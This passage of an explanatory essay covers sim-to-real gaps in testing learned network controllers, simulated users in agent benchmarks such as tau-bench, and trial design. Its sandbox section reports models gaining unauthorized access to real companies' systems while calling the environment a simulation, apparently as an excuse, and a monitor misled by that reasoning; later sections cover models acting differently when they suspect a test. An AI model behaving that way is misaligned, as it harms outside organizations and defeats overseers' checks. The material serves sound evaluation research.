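Plume is only part of the explanation. Even without Plume, Unagi stalled 45% less than the CausalSim-tuned algorithm and had 0.27 dB better picture quality. Maguro, which used Plume, stalled 75% less than the CausalSim-tuned algorithm. Compared with Unagi, Plume was associated with a further reduction in stalling of about 55%, with almost no change in picture quality.

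The comparison between Maguro and Unagi is the most informative because they differed mainly in how the training program chose traces. But each was the best of four networks trained from different random seeds, so one may have done better by luck. In simulation, the average over four networks also favoured Plume, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to Plume. In the March to October 2022 data, Unagi improved picture quality but stalled about as much as the other leading algorithms. Its 45% reduction in stalls appeared only in the later period, when it was compared with a different set of algorithms.

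Gelato differed from the retrained Pensieve in many other ways. It optimized for SSIM and took SSIM data as input, kept a longer history of stalls, used a different network and trained on compressed scores. Its simulator used chunk sizes and picture qualities from Puffer's logs rather than artificial videos, and its training set was large, with 40,000 traces. No live test changed these features one at a time.

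In simulation, Patel and colleagues put Pensieve's original network into Gelato's training environment and gave it Plume's dynamic weights. Plume improved the network significantly, but it still performed worse than Gelato. So the design of the network and its inputs seems to matter even when the simulator and training settings are the same. No one ran this version of Pensieve on Puffer.

The live results show that replay can be useful for training despite its missing dynamics. Gelato's simulator also calculated throughput from logged download times, and Plume changed only which traces the simulator used. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Plume can't help if the traces are incomplete or the live conditions have shifted.

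A simulator can also train a good agent without accurately predicting how that agent will perform. Training mainly requires the simulator to favour the right choice in each situation, while predicting the agent's stall ratio also requires accurate download times and situations that occur about as often as they do in real sessions. Gelato's simulator correctly ranked it above BBA and MPC, but that doesn't show that the simulator's other rankings are reliable. Gelato also had the advantage of training on logs from the service that tested it.

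### Remy and the limits of a designer's assumptions

A congestion controller limits how much data a sender may have in transit at once. A limit that is too low wastes capacity, while one that is too high makes packets wait in queues or get lost. Throughput is largely the result of the controller's decisions, so replaying recorded throughput is even less suitable here than in video streaming, and a simulator has to model the network path itself.

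Remy, an early learned approach, built its controller before deployment. Its designers specified a goal and their assumptions about the networks and traffic the controller would face, and an optimizer searched for rules that scored well in simulations of those networks. Rules that excel in these simulations can therefore perform poorly on a real network that doesn't fit the assumptions. Yan and colleagues note that Remy's controllers did well in simulation but had inconsistent results on real networks.

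### Calibrating an emulator on real paths

Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Pantheon*, tried to choose an emulator's settings from measurements instead. Pantheon was a shared test system with computers on wired, cellular and Wi-Fi connections in several countries. It regularly ran about a dozen congestion controllers on each path and published the results.

The team judged an emulator by whether it could replace a real path without changing how the controllers performed. They defined its error as

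average of |emulated result − real result| ÷ real result,

taken over every controller's average throughput and its 95th-percentile delay, the delay that only the slowest 5% of packets exceed. If a controller gets 50 Mbps with a delay of 100 ms on the real path, and 45 Mbps with 120 ms in the emulator, the two errors are 10% and 20%, for an average of 15%.

The emulators had five settings: link speed, minimum delay, queue size, random packet loss rate, and whether packets arrived at regular or random intervals. An automatic search tried combinations of these settings for about two hours per path, using 30 cloud machines. For a wired path to China, the error fell as the team added settings.

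| Settings in the emulator | Error |
|---|---|
| Link speed | 211.8% |
| Link speed and delay | 189.7% |
| Link speed, delay and queue size | 32.3% |
| Link speed, delay, queue size and random loss | 17.7% |

The details an emulator needs to include depend on the network path, and a designer who guessed them might have spent effort on ones that didn't matter. On one path, an emulator with the right speed and delay was still useless because it had the wrong queue. On a cellular path in Colombia, switching from regular to random arrivals cut the emulator's error from 23.7% to 13.0%.

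Across seven test settings on six paths, the error ranged from 12.7% to 25.1% and averaged about 17%. The emulators roughly preserved the ranking of the controllers. When the team left one controller out of the calibration and then predicted its performance, the error was only slightly higher, at about 20%, so the settings seem to describe the path rather than just fit the controllers used to choose them.

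An average error of 17% is good for such a simple model, but if two controllers differ by 5% in throughput, the emulator can reliably rank them only if its errors affect both in nearly the same way. The calibration also covered only continuous transfers at full speed, so a low error is weak evidence that the emulator is accurate for web pages, video chunks or competition between different controllers.

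Conditions also vary widely between paths and over time. On a cellular path from Brazil to Colombia, the controller PCC achieved at least 80% of the best throughput, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. On a cellular path in California, it had 52% of the best throughput and the lowest delay. In a repeat of the Brazil test two days later, Vegas, an older controller, had 23% less throughput and less than half the delay than in the first test. An emulator calibrated on one day may therefore be inaccurate later that week.

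### What calibration does for training

The study by Yan, Ma and colleagues also includes a counterpart to the emulator-trained Fugu. They trained one version of Indigo, their learned controller, on 24 artificial networks with fixed speeds and delays, unlimited queues and no packet loss, and another on those networks plus the calibrated emulators.

Indigo learns by imitating an ideal controller, which exists only in the emulator because the path's true properties are known there. On a simple 12 Mbps path with a round trip of 100 ms, the ideal amount of data in transit is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 megabits, or about 100 full-size packets. Every 10 milliseconds, Indigo can halve its limit on packets in transit, double it, raise or lower it by 10 packets, or leave it alone. During training, Indigo makes its own choices, and the training program labels each situation it reaches with the ideal action. This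 avoids the problem Ross's group described, in which an imitator never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

On three real wired paths, the version with calibrated emulators usually did better than the other version and never did worse. No other controller had both higher throughput and lower delay. This suggests that realistic emulators can improve a trained agent's performance in real use. However, one of the three paths, between a site in India and an Amazon data centre there, was also used for calibration, so the result is stronger evidence for familiar paths than for new ones.

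Pantheon helped other groups develop at least four controllers. According to Pantheon's *The Training Ground for Internet Congestion Control Research*, the project no longer accepts new controllers or runs experiments. Its published emulators still model network paths as they were several years ago.

### Recent results on controllers and bitrate choice

A single emulator setting can change how well a learned congestion controller appears to perform. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) examined Astraea, a learned controller with exceptional published results for quickly reaching a fair share of a link. Its designers' code enabled fair queuing, in which the link itself divides capacity among connections, so the published results were partly due to the queue. With an ordinary queue, Astraea was very good but not exceptional.

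Astraea shared capacity fairly at round-trip times of 10 to 140 ms, the range it was trained on, but less fairly at 160 to 200 ms. In 404 hours of emulated tests, Mazilu and colleagues found that all the learned controllers they tested underperformed when bandwidth and delay kept changing.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, reached a conclusion more favourable to learned controllers. They trained an adversary to disturb either the network or the controller's measurements, within realistic limits. Both learned and hand-designed controllers performed worse, but the learned ones were generally more robust. The two studies used different disturbances, so both could be right. Neither was a field trial, and together they don't establish which type is more robust on the internet.

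*Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes LingXi, which adjusts the goals of a bitrate algorithm to individual viewers. The paper reports a ten-day field test on 8% of a video service's traffic, with 30 million daily users. Watch time rose by 0.146% and bitrate by 0.103%, while stall time fell by 1.287%.

These gains are closer to ABRL's at Facebook than to Gelato's on Puffer, perhaps because large services have already tuned their algorithms. They are also far smaller than the 17% error of Pantheon's emulators. An emulator could help engineers reject bad versions of such a system, but it would need much smaller errors, or errors that nearly cancel, to confirm a 1% improvement.

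### Why one simulator is not enough

Driving simulators can give different results even on simple tests. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping program on a 70-metre road with three curves in three simulators, as described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two, so a tester using only one could have reported either result, depending on which they chose.

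MultiSim searches for roads on which a driving program fails in more than one simulator. About 70% of the failures it found occurred across simulators, compared with 47% for a search that used only one. Engineers are therefore less likely to spend time on failures caused by a single simulator's quirks. But a failure in all three simulators may still not occur on a real road, and one that appears in only one simulator may be real if the other two don't model its cause.

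*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the predictions of two general-purpose simulators and compared them with results from a separate, detailed simulation of a physical small-scale car. Together, the two simulators predicted the car's failures in that simulation better than either did alone. Because the comparison was with another simulation, the improvement may not carry over fully to the physical car.

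Agreement between two tests is useful only if they could have given different results. *ReForge* ranked four ABR algorithms in a simulator and then in a real browser player, and got the same order. In the browser, its own algorithm scored 2.519, RobustMPC 2.309, a version of its own algorithm without later revisions 2.264, and Pensieve 1.856. This is good evidence that the simulator modeled the player adequately. However, both tests used the same traces to set the download speeds, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the traces represented real networks.

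### Turning a disagreement into a measurement

Yan recommends assuming that simulated results don't represent real performance unless there is explicit evidence that they do. A tester can look for that evidence in four steps:

1. Calibrate the simulator on measurements of the real system, using several policies.
2. Test it on a policy that played no part in the calibration and whose live result is known.
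3. Run the candidates in at least two simulators that differ in an assumption that could affect the ranking.
4. If the ranking changes, treat that assumption as the cause of the simulated win, and measure it in the real system.

In this invented example, a video service uses a controller called Old and wants to know whether another controller, New, would cause fewer stalls. New keeps less video in its buffer but reacts faster to ordinary changes in speed. Simulator A has no competing traffic, while Simulator B adds a competing download for 20% of viewing time.

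| Condition | Old stalls | New stalls |
|---|---|---|
| No competing download | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| During a competing download | 0.60% | 1.00% |
| Simulator A, overall | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Simulator B, overall | 0.20% | 0.26% |

Simulator A favours New and Simulator B favours Old. Averaging their results would not help, because the average would depend on B's arbitrary choice of 20%. If competing downloads really take up a share q of viewing time, the two controllers tie when

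0.10(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.07(1 − q) + 1.00q.

This gives q = 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7%. New is better below that share and Old is better above it. The service now has a specific quantity to measure, and a rough estimate may be enough. Anything from 1% to 4%, for example, would favour New.

The service could also estimate q from Old's live stall ratio. If that ratio is 0.11%, then 0.10 + 0.50q = 0.11, so q is 2%. With q at 2%, New should stall about 0.09% of the time.

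But a tester who adjusts one number to match one live result can easily hide another fault. Old's extra stalls might come from sudden changes in delay, which neither simulator includes. The service should therefore test the adjusted simulator on a third controller. Suppose this controller stalls 0.12% of the time without competing traffic and 0.90% with it. At a share of 2%, the simulator predicts about 0.14%. A live result close to that would support the calibration. A live result of 0.25% would mean the simulator still lacks something important, and New's predicted win would no longer be reliable.

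The third controller should also keep a small buffer, as New does. If it keeps a large one, as Old does, an accurate prediction for it provides little evidence that the prediction for New is accurate.

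## Testing AI agents with simulated users and sandboxes

Interactive tests of customer service agents usually use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. The results predict performance in deployment only if that model leads the agent into roughly the same situations as real customers would.

### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced one of the most widely used of these tests. It covers customer service at an imaginary online shop, with 115 tasks, and an imaginary airline, with 50. Each task has five parts:

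1. A database. The shop's contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
2. Tools, which are functions that the agent calls to read or change the database.
3. A written policy for the agent. For example, the shop exchanges an order only after delivery.
4. An instruction for the simulated customer, which the agent never sees.
5. A record of what the database should contain at the end.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The simulated customer sees this instruction and the agent's messages, but not the agent's use of tools. When it ends the conversation, a program multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

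score = (database is correct) × (agent gave the required information)

To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other changes and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

The check works regardless of how the conversation is worded, but only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao's team therefore ran trial conversations between language models and rewrote the customers' instructions until the team saw no ambiguity in them.

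Because the simulated customer's wording varies, repeating a task also tests whether the agent is consistent. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With 6 successes in 8 trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is much higher, at 27/28, or 96%.

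GPT-4o, the best agent tested in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

Newer tests, including *T1-Bench* (2026), keep the basic design of pairing an agent with a simulated customer. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can also use tools, as a caller to technical support might. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and covers ten domains.

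### Putting people in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers.

They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its similarity to people. The score is the average of six parts, four of which compare how customers behave. For each behaviour, such as the share of messages containing a polite phrase, the similarity is

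100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48.

The fifth part groups tasks by difficulty and compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The sixth compares ratings of the agent after the conversation. The team also compared groups of people with one another to find out how high a score is realistic.

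| Part of the score | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for and expressing clarity | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Overall | 76.0 | 92.7 |

In the transcripts, 29% of human users' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give more information at once. In one task, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier and gave details only when the agent asked for them, while GPT-4o took three turns.

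As a simulated user, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, did so in only 3.0%. When conversations went badly, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else. The evidence for this last difference is rough because it comes from counting certain words in every message, not just those that followed an agent's mistake.

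A simulator can have a low similarity score and still predict task success well. Communication style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, and the agent's success rate accounts for less than 4% of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 overall, but it matched people on the agent's success rate as closely as the groups of people matched one another. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the score separately, which seems right.

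The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with human users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It was lower than with people when the users were played by the four models trained specially to imitate them, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' poor instruction-following, so a simulator that makes the agent's job harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

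Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but the task instructions may also have contributed. Yao's team revised them until language models could act on them without ambiguity, and people may read the same words differently. A participant can make the agent fail the database check by forgetting an assigned preference, which can't happen with real customers because they aren't assigned any. Real customers could therefore be easier or harder for the agent than these participants were.

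### Hard tasks, easier tasks and different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) also replaced simulated customers with people, this time in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each of the shop's tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of these tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

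For the US participants, the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Tasks with a 0% success rate in simulation had a 30.8% success rate with people, while those with a 60% rate in simulation had only a 39.0% rate with people.

Part of this pattern is probably a statistical effect of how the team chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks therefore probably landed in the hardest group by chance, and would have had higher success rates in a second round with the same simulator. When the team reran the simulation with a request to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, though some of that movement may also have been due to chance.

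Both studies found that simulation overestimated agents' success on average. Across Seshadri's 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time in simulation and 45.2% of the time with US participants. Zhou and colleagues' success rates are averages over all tasks, which can hide errors in opposite directions.

The mix of tasks can even change the direction of the average error. Suppose a test contains only the two kinds of task just described, and a share h of them are the hardest kind. The errors cancel when

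30.8h = 21.0(1 − h),

which gives h = 41%. With more of the hardest tasks than that, the simulation would underestimate the agent, and with fewer it would overestimate it. The studies also used different agents, and Seshadri's team removed personality descriptions from the instructions, so the sizes of their errors aren't directly comparable.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri's team kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

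The simulated users also matched some groups of people better than others. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
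| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two US groups remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

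The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The calibration errors are also less precise than they look, because random variation always increases an average of absolute gaps. By a rough calculation, even a perfect simulator would show an error of about 5 points in a group of 40 people. The error for African American Vernacular English speakers was well above that, at 20.3 points.

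Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri's team examined 45 failures of each kind and judged the agent alone responsible for 49% of the simulated failures but 24% of the failures with people. In the conversations with people, the customer was usually responsible. A developer who reads only simulated failures may fix the agent's use of tools and neglect its handling of confused or incomplete requests.

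### When τ-bench's check gives the wrong answer

Both studies measured success with τ-bench's database check, but Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that passing it doesn't guarantee real success. For example, an agent can pass after returning an item without asking for confirmation, even though this breaks the shop's policy. An agent can also pass by doing nothing when the policy requires a refusal and the customer needs no particular information, because the database is already correct.

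Zhou and colleagues point out that later audits found further problems with the tasks and scoring. These problems may have affected the exact success rates in both studies. Comparisons between people and simulators are more reliable because both had the same tasks, but a faulty task may still affect the two differently.

Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. In some of the second group, the agent may have correctly refused the request, since 81% of the conversations that participants described as blocked by policy passed the check.

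Participants who disagreed with the database check may have been wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent broke a rule or changed the wrong order. The check is better at finding such errors, but a customer's opinion is better evidence of whether the service was frustrating. Simulated opinions are a poor replacement for real ones. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale spanning only two points.

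### Medical advice to real and simulated patients

The simulated user has a larger role in testing a medical assistant than in τ-bench. In τ-bench, the agent does the work once it has the necessary information, but a medical assistant's advice helps only if the person understands and uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

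Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources of information, such as an internet search. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

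The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a third test, language models played the patients, consulted the same three assistants and answered the same questions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

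Participants who used their usual sources chose the right action about as often as those with an AI assistant, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Testing the models alone would not have shown this.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with people, compared with at least 91% when the models had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. People also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

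The simulated patients reproduced about half of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions, so they captured some of the difficulty of communicating. But they predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. For the choice of action, the slopes relating human to simulated accuracy were only 0.20 to 0.33. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than another, people did about 10 points better. For naming conditions, there was no clear relationship.

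Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Running more copies of the same patient would have made the averages more precise without adding the variety found among people.

The human data are from 2024, so the scores don't describe current assistants. Participants also acted out written scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. But a language model playing a patient was a poor predictor of what people did with the same advice, and better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix that.

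### Sandboxes and real systems

A sandbox gives an agent artificial systems to act on, such as a copy of a website or an isolated computer network, so its mistakes do no harm outside the sandbox. Testers can therefore include tasks that would be too dangerous to try on real systems. But an agent may behave differently when it treats its surroundings as artificial, and it can misjudge whether they are.

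*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

In the most serious case, the model repeatedly described its environment as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic's researchers later replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that its claims to be in a simulation were at least partly an excuse to continue.

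Another model identified its target as a real company but treated its actions as permitted. In replays, it acted against the target about 69% of the time, and adding evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A sandbox test that varied only how real the systems looked would have missed the effect of permission, which mattered most for this model.

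Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. A realistic copy of a network would not have revealed the misbehaviour without the misleading instructions and the impossible task.

The company then built a simulated version of the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original case, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models had described at least part of the situation as fake. This time that description was correct, so the rates are hard to apply to real systems.

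The difficulty is clearer if the rate of harmful actions is split in two:

harm rate = b × h₁ + (1 − b) × h₂

Here b is the share of runs in which the model treats the situation as artificial, h₁ is the harm rate in those runs, and h₂ is the harm rate in the others. In an invented example, b is 80% in a sandbox, h₁ is 40% and h₂ is zero, so the overall harm rate is 32%. If b were 2% in deployment, the overall rate would fall to 0.8%. But a model that treats situations as artificial whenever that is convenient might have a much higher b in deployment.

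The calculation also assumes that the model's belief causes its actions. If the model chooses an action first and justifies it afterward, stronger evidence that the situation is real might change only the justification. A tester can investigate this by changing the evidence and watching what the model does, as Anthropic did in its replays, but counting the model's statements about simulation isn't enough.

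Such statements can also mislead an automatic judge. In the most serious case, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

### How suspicion of a test changes the score

A model that suspects it is being tested can appear safer or less safe than it would be in deployment. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that refuse a harmful request because they recognize a safety test, and others that comply because the request seems hypothetical.

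In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests and varied how the prompt described the situation. With no description, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

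The results of Nayan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that tests overstate how safely models will behave in deployment. The models were more cautious when told they were being graded, but also when told the situation was real, so an ordinary test might understate their caution. Real users also rarely say that a situation is real. Most of the models were much smaller than the leading ones, in which these effects may be larger or smaller.

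A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined could be used to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. This doesn't show that the difference affected the models' behavior, and some of the signal may come from formatting. When Nayan and colleagues separated a prompt's format from its purpose, several models that had seemed good at detecting tests did no better than chance.

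*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates a model's suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. The institute summarized coding tasks its staff had given to an agent, then ran those tasks in its test environment. Because the tasks were similar, a difference in suspicion would point to the environment.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may distort test results less when it comes from the task than when it comes from the sandbox. If deployed agents receive the same unusual requests, they will probably be suspicious too. But if the task would never occur in deployment, making the sandbox more realistic may not help much. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected models' suspicion more than the realism of the scenario did.

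More realistic tests can produce very different scores. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. The earlier tests may have exaggerated the problem, but because both the environments and the nudges changed, the result doesn't show how much realism contributed.

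Real conversations are a good starting point for realistic tests because models rarely mistake them for tests. Williams and colleagues found this with replayed ChatGPT conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions in simulation and has a judge pick the more realistic of a simulated and a real transcript. A third of the real sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify a simulation from the agent's misbehaviour alone.

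Another approach is to change the model during the test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a kind of code annotation more often in tests than in deployment. When they adjusted its internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, it behaved in tests as it did in deployment. They knew what deployed behaviour looked like because they had created the difference. With an ordinary model, a tester would find it much harder to tell whether the adjustment had worked or had changed something else.

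### Making simulated users useful

Simulated users are cheap, and a tester can repeat the same task with them hundreds of times. They are good for finding broken tools, checking whether a change has made an agent worse, and rejecting very weak agents. Zhou and colleagues defend using them for fast experiments and broad comparisons between models.

The defence is reasonable for large differences, but neither τ-bench study directly tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with real people. Zhou's team repeated part of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers. A simulator could rank agents wrongly if it gives a bigger advantage to those that depend on complete, polite requests.

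As with network simulators, running several user simulators can reveal results that depend on how one model behaves, but the simulators may share a bias. Most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study were too favourable to the agent, so averaging their results would not have removed the error.

A tester therefore also needs some people to do the same tasks with the same agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller human sample that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks, with a report of whether the agents' ranking stays the same. If the sample is random, it can also correct the simulated success rate:

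corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks + (human rate − simulated rate on the sample)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of all simulated tasks. On a sample of these tasks, it succeeds 60% of the time with people and 72% with simulated users. The corrected rate is 75 + (60 − 72) = 63%.

The corrected estimate is more precise than the human result alone only if the simulator is good at predicting which tasks people find hard. When there are many more simulated tasks than human ones, this requires the slope relating human to simulated success to be above 0.5. The slopes in Bean and colleagues' study were 0.33 or less, so the correction would probably have made the estimate noisier there. A tester can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight, or by ignoring them when the slope is near zero.

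The human sample is also limited because people acting out a task have less at stake than real customers. Only a trial in real work can include those stakes. The sample should at least resemble the agent's future users, and the tester should report results for each user group separately, because a correction based on the average user could still be badly wrong for one group.

Changing a simulator's instructions is not a reliable substitute for testing with real users. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

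Asking the simulated customer to be less polite also had mixed effects in Seshadri and colleagues' study. It reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while using a Kenyan name and home city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

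## Designing a randomized trial large enough to decide

Real people and networks vary so much that two identical algorithms can get quite different results in a field trial. The tester therefore needs enough data to tell a real difference from chance, and has to make several design choices before seeing any results. Puffer's eight-month trial is a useful example because Yan's team published its data, its code and many of its doubts.

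### The question and the main measure

A useful trial question specifies the versions to compare, the users to include, the main measure and the smallest difference that would change the decision. For example, a video service might ask whether Fugu cuts the stall ratio by at least 15% compared with BBA, among everyone who starts a stream, without lowering SSIM by more than 0.1 dB.

Puffer's trial compared five algorithms on four measures. Five algorithms make 10 pairs, so there were 40 possible comparisons. Even if the algorithms had been identical, about two of the 40 would have passed the usual 5% test of significance. A tester who chooses the main measure after seeing the results can easily choose one that shows such a chance difference.

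Medical researchers have the same problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans. In 62% of the published reports, at least one main outcome was new, missing or different from the plan. Plans sometimes change for good reasons, and the guide recommends reporting each major change, when it was made and why.

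### Streams, sessions or viewers

A trial can randomly assign an algorithm to each stream, session or viewer. Puffer assigned one to each session, so a viewer who reloaded the page could get a different algorithm.

Assigning an algorithm to each stream would have given the most units, but a session would then have contained several algorithms, so the team could not have compared the algorithms by time on the player. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains that the unit of assignment can't be smaller than the unit being measured. Assigning an algorithm to each viewer would have shown whether people returned more often under one algorithm, and it would have kept a frustrating session with one algorithm from affecting a viewer's patience with the next. However, it would have given fewer units than assigning one to each session.

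The number of units matters because outcomes within a unit tend to be similar. Streams in the same session usually share a connection, so if one stalls, the next is more likely to stall too. A second stream from the same session therefore adds less information than a stream from a stranger. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the amount of data needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

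Here m is the average number of observations per assigned unit, and ρ is the intracluster correlation. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ as the variance between units divided by the total variance, which is the sum of the variance between and within units. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1, and assigning whole units requires no extra observations. If ρ is 1, every observation in a unit is the same, so more observations from that unit add no information. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with groups of 20 and a ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so a trial that assigns whole groups needs almost twice as many people as one that assigns individuals.

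Puffer's main analysis covered 637,189 streams from about 245,000 sessions, or 2.6 per session. If ρ were 0.2, an invented value, the design effect would be 1.32, and the streams would be equivalent to about 483,000 independent ones. If Puffer had randomized viewers instead of sessions, counting each internet address as one viewer, each unit would have contained about 12 streams. With the same ρ, the design effect would be about 3.1, and the streams would be equivalent to about 200,000 independent ones.

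The formula assumes that all units are the same size, but some Puffer viewers flicked through many channels and others watched only one. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the largest unit's size for m to be cautious. A tester who ignores the similarity within units will underestimate the variance, as *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns, and will get too many false positives.

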